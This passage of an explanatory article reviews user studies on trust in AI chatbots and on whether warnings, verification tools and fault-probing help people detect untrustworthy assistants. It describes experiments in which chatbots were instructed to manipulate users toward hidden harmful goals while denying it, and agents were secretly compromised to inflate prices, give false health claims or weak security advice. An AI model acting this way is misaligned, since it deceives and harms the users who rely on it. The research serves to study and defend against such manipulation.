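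Pataranutaporn suggested to Axios that people may prefer to think well of the chatbot or to judge it for themselves. By then, they also had their own evidence from talking to it for up to half an hour, and it may not have tried to sell them anything.

#### How the conversations changed

The researchers also used two software tools to score how positive each message was. When people judged the GPT-3 chatbot manipulative, both their messages and its replies had grown more negative over the conversation. When people judged it caring, its replies had grown slightly more positive according to one tool, but their own messages showed no reliable change.

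MIT News describes this as a feedback loop, in which people who think the chatbot is caring write more positively and receive more positive replies. The evidence is stronger for the negative half of the loop, but even there, a message's position in the conversation explained at most about 3% of the variation in tone. The analysis also grouped people by what they concluded about the chatbot, so a bad conversation could have led people to think it was manipulative, rather than the other way around. Grouping them by the description they had heard would separate these two explanations.

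Ed Finn, one of the researchers, told ASU News that it is very hard to regain trust after a bad start (*Friend or foe?*, 2023). That may be true, but nobody in this study tried to restore trust after the warning.

The remaining participants used a version of ELIZA, a simple rule-based program from the 1960s. They rated its trustworthiness between 1.8 and 2.1 on average, whichever description of its motives they had heard. They strongly agreed that ELIZA often said things that made no sense, and a flattering description did not make up for that.

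### Warnings during a conversation

People who used the GPT-3 chatbot heard one general claim about it and then interpreted its replies themselves. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* tested warnings attached to particular replies. Its 488 US participants asked for advice from a chatbot that the researchers had instructed to steer them towards a hidden, harmful goal. For example, the chatbot might nudge someone who asked about managing money towards high-risk decisions.

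After the chatbot's third reply, an interface called DISARM showed 238 of the participants a notice that the chatbot could be manipulative. It also labelled manipulative replies, which participants could click to see the tactic, such as flattery, and the hidden aim it might serve. The other 250 participants saw no warnings.

| Average rating (1 to 7) | No warnings | Warnings | Difference in standard deviations |
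|---|---|---|---|
| The chatbot had good intentions | 5.02 | 3.51 | −0.84 |
| It was ethical | 4.59 | 2.81 | −0.85 |
| It was capable | 5.09 | 4.09 | −0.52 |
| I plan to act on at least some of its advice | 4.24 | 3.23 | −0.52 |

People who received no warning rated the intentions of a chatbot that was manipulating them as fairly good. Warnings lowered that rating considerably but had a smaller effect on people's plans to act on the chatbot's advice.

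The warnings also protected people's opinions. Before and after the conversation, participants rated how true a statement about their topic was, from 0 to 100. Those who saw no warnings moved an average of 15.3 points towards the view the chatbot was promoting, compared with 3.3 points for those who saw warnings. The difference was 0.50 standard deviations, close to the effect on plans to act. These opinion ratings are better evidence of protection than the ratings of the chatbot's character, where participants may partly have been repeating what the warning had just told them.

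At the end of the study, the researchers told everyone about the chatbot's hidden goal. Among people who had not seen DISARM's warnings, the average rating of intention to act on the advice then fell from 4.24 to 3.63. That was still higher than the 3.23 average among people who had seen the warnings, measured before they were told about the goal. A warning may work better while someone is still weighing the advice than after they have accepted it. But DISARM also showed people which sentences were manipulative, so the two groups differed in more than timing.

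People in the group with warnings rarely questioned the chatbot's motives. Of 1,927 messages from this group, 4.6% challenged the chatbot's intentions, 28.4% disputed what it had said and 40.5% offered no resistance. One user asked whether the chatbot was being manipulative, received a reassurance and replied, "Interesting, I am not sure I believe you." The user was right to doubt it, because the chatbot had instructions to hide its aim no matter what anyone asked.

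Users who more often disputed the content tended to move slightly less towards the chatbot's goal, but challenging its motives was not reliably linked to which way users moved. These are only correlations, and people who were hard to persuade may have argued more.

DISARM read the manipulative chatbot's tactic and aim from a plan the chatbot recorded before writing each reply. A tool for ordinary chatbots would lack such a plan. When the researchers tried to identify tactics from the text alone, two of them agreed only moderately with each other, and a language model's labels hardly matched theirs.

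A real warning system would therefore make mistakes. Every participant in the experiment talked to a manipulative chatbot, so the results can't show whether mistaken warnings would make people unfairly suspicious of a well-meaning one. This is a concern because the warning about the GPT-3 chatbot lowered its trustworthiness ratings, even though other people were told the same chatbot was caring.

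#### Warnings in everyday use

*Safety Nudges* (Elangovan, Wedgwood and colleagues, 2026) tested a browser extension that works with ordinary chatbots. After each reply, a separate language model, by default from a different company, checks for 14 kinds of problem, such as overconfidence, flattery and invented facts. If it finds one, a small label appears under the reply, and users can click for an explanation. One category covers chatbots that present themselves as having humanlike feelings, which would include "I care about you", but no category is specifically for claims to be honest.

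Forty-five frequent chatbot users spent two weeks with an extension that showed them warnings about chatbots' possible harms. Nearly all said it had made them more aware of these harms, but this did not necessarily lead to visible changes in how they used chatbots. One participant described putting less emotion into prompts after noticing how often the replies were flattering. People will probably report more awareness after seeing the warnings, so changes in behaviour would be stronger evidence that the extension had an effect.

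Warnings also compete with the task for the user's attention. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) secretly compromised AI agents and had 303 people work with them. An AI travel agent, for instance, inflated one company's price to make another look better. When asked afterwards whether they had noticed anything unusual in the agent's output, participants answered "yes" or "unsure" in 8.6% of cases with a single disclaimer at the start, 20.0% with a small reminder beside each reply and 25.0% with an alert that interrupted the work when something looked suspicious.

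The paper describes three groups of about 100 people but gives counts of 183, 60 and 60 beside these percentages. If those are the totals, the reminder and the alert differed by only three cases. The alert may still be better than a disclaimer, but most people who received it noticed nothing wrong. Knowing the stakes didn't help much either. Participants rated a medical task as having the most serious consequences, yet noticed a problem in only 7.3% of cases.

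A general disclaimer may not change trust. In *AI talking science*, Greussing, Hendriks and colleagues tested a disclaimer about a chatbot's uncertain training data with 508 people who received information about nanoparticles in sunscreen. The disclaimer had no significant effect on how trustworthy they found the chatbot or how credible they found the information. Li and colleagues say security warnings often increase trust in agents because users take them as a sign of transparency.

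### What users find out for themselves

Checking an answer gives users evidence about it that doesn't depend on anyone's account of the assistant's motives. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) describes an experiment by Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar in which 477 people tried an AI health assistant that gave them false information, including the claim that ginger can treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy. People found the information more credible when the assistant wrote in a more conversational style.

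Some participants saw an icon warning that the information might be wrong. Others had a button for checking whether evidence supported the answer, and clicking it was optional for some and required for others. Another group had no way to check. Trust fell only among people who clicked the button, which nearly half of those given the option did.

People who chose to click may already have been more doubtful than those who didn't, so the version with a compulsory click gives better evidence that checking itself lowers trust. Participants learned that a claim was false, but not why. The assistant could have been careless, badly trained or set up to mislead, but a user doesn't need to know which to avoid a useless cancer treatment.

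The same problem of self-selection affects *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025). People trusted answers with citations more than answers without them, but those who checked the citations more often tended to trust the answers less. Checking may have shown them that the sources were poor, or they may have checked because they already doubted the answers. People also trusted answers with random citations less than answers with accurate ones, so at least some readers noticed the difference.

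#### Looking for faults and trusting more

People who test a chatbot in general, rather than one particular claim, can come to trust it more. Tolsdorf, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *How Probing for Problems and Bias Affects Perceptions of AI Chatbot Trustworthiness*, asked 254 people in the United States to look for problematic, questionable or unfair responses from a chatbot. In 551 conversations, participants mostly tried subjects from their everyday use and often failed to find the problems they expected. Afterwards they rated the chatbot as more trustworthy than before, whether or not they had found any problems.

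Finding nothing is good evidence only if the search would probably have revealed a problem if there were one. Suppose a user is 90% confident that an assistant is well-meaning, and that a short search would find something troubling in 5% of well-meaning assistants, because of ordinary mistakes, and in 10% of ill-meaning ones. The user's confidence should rise only to about 90.5% if the search finds nothing, and fall to about 82% if it finds something.

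Trust can reasonably rise even after someone finds a problem. Someone who expected a chatbot to be biased in every conversation, and found one biased answer in ten, has learned that it is better than they thought. Participants also saw during the conversations that the chatbot was useful, and Tolsdorf and colleagues think people relied heavily on usefulness and performance when judging its trustworthiness. The increase may therefore have come from using the chatbot rather than from searching for faults.

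Under either explanation, a few trouble-free conversations are not good evidence of an assistant's motives. An assistant set to favour one brand of saucepan could still answer questions about history, grammar and soup recipes well. The University of Maryland's *Rethinking the “Charisma Trap” in Human-AI Interaction* adds that people who have found an assistant helpful are likely to trust their own impression over an outside warning of bias. Such a warning might be based on thousands of tests that no user could repeat.

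### Opinions of assistants and of their developers

Before their conversations, participants in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* rated AI assistants in general on scales from 1 to 7. About 81% rated assistants above the midpoint for giving useful and competent advice, 67% for being honest about what they are trying to do, and 55% for having users' best interests in mind. When rating their own comfort with acting on an assistant's advice without double-checking it, 31% answered above the midpoint.

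The participants were paid volunteers on a research website, and more than half used AI almost every day, so these figures don't represent the public. The figures do show that people can think an assistant is honest and still want to check its advice, which makes sense if they worry about mistakes.

People may also acknowledge a risk without expecting to encounter it. *I know it's not right, but that's what it said to do* (Lit, Crowder and colleagues, 2025) summarises a large survey by Tolsdorf and colleagues, which found that people worried about misinformation, discrimination and offensive language from chatbots but thought they were unlikely to encounter any of these.

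None of these questions measures belief in a developer's safety claims, such as the claim that it has tested an assistant for dangerous behaviour. People can trust an assistant and its developer to different degrees, so each survey question would need to name the speaker and the claim.

Experience with one assistant can also affect opinions of others. By the end of the DISARM experiment, people in both groups thought AI assistants in general were less honest than they had thought at the start. Belief that assistants have users' best interests in mind fell reliably only among those who had seen warnings during the conversation, from 4.61 to 4.18.

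### Why suspicion doesn't always reduce reliance

A suspicious user may still have good reason to follow an assistant's advice. Suppose that good advice about a savings account would gain the user $50 and bad advice would cost $100. The advice is then worth following if it is more than two-thirds likely to be good. Suppose also that well-meaning assistants give good advice 95% of the time, while ill-meaning ones recommend the account that pays their developer a commission, which is a good choice 50% of the time. A user who thinks the assistant is only 40% likely to be well-meaning should then expect its advice to be good 68% of the time, which is just enough to make it worth following.

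A user who is 90% sure that the assistant is well-meaning can expect its advice to be good 90.5% of the time. If a warning lowers that confidence to 50%, the figure falls to 72.5%, and the user should still follow the advice. They should ignore it only if their confidence drops below about 37%. A researcher who recorded only whether the user took the advice would see no effect from a warning that had nearly halved the user's confidence.

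The effect would appear if the user could pay to check. A perfect check is worth up to $9.50 before the warning, because it has a 9.5% chance of preventing a $100 loss, and up to $27.50 after the warning. Suspicion should therefore often increase checking before it reduces reliance, and the price people will pay for a check can reveal suspicion that may not show up in their final choice.

This calculation doesn't explain every case. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports an experiment with chatbots that flattered or too readily agreed with people describing a personal conflict. Warning labels changed how people saw the chatbot but did not reduce its influence on them. The researchers measured that influence by asking people how right they thought they had been and whether they should apologise or otherwise put things right. Someone can discount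 a flatterer's praise and still remember the excuse that came with it, such as "You had every reason to be angry", which may seem persuasive whoever says it.

People may also comply because the situation seems to require it. Lit and colleagues asked 15 people to set up the security of a work laptop with help from a chatbot. It gave sound advice for the first three tasks and harmful advice for the last two, such as choosing a password of three or four characters. Eight people followed all the harmful advice and four followed some of it. But the participants believed they were testing the chatbot, had no internet access, and were asked in at least some of the instructions to base their settings on its advice. Following the advice was partly a way of completing the task, so it can't be read simply as trust.

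The wording of the questions also affects the size of the gap. The DISARM participants rated whether they planned to act on "at least some" of the advice, which a single useful tip could justify. A question about following all of it might have shown a larger fall. Comparing effects in standard deviations doesn't solve this, because each effect still depends on what the question asks and how much people's answers vary. Tolsdorf, Luo and colleagues, in *On a Scale of 1 to 5*, found a shortage of validated questionnaires for perceptions of AI, which makes such comparisons harder.

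Question order matters too, because asking about deception can itself make people suspicious. DISARM also asked people to say in their own words what the assistant was trying to achieve, before revealing its goal. Asking this before any ratings of honesty or intentions would give a cleaner measure of what people had noticed for themselves.

The proposed saucepan experiment, which compares a purchase with a factual question, could also separate suspicion about the assistant's motives from doubts about its ability. People who only doubt its ability should pay for checks equally often in both cases. The experiment should include assistants that deserve suspicion and assistants that don't, because a warning could make people check both kinds more often, which would make them warier without helping them tell the two apart.

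The same design could compare an assistant's statement about itself with an outsider's statement about it, which none of these experiments did. One group could read "This assistant is not trying to deceive you" from an independent tester, while another read "I am not trying to deceive you" from the assistant. Half of each group would also see what the tester had checked. The tester's statement should increase reliance even without these details if people respond to the tester's independence, but mainly with them if people respond to evidence.
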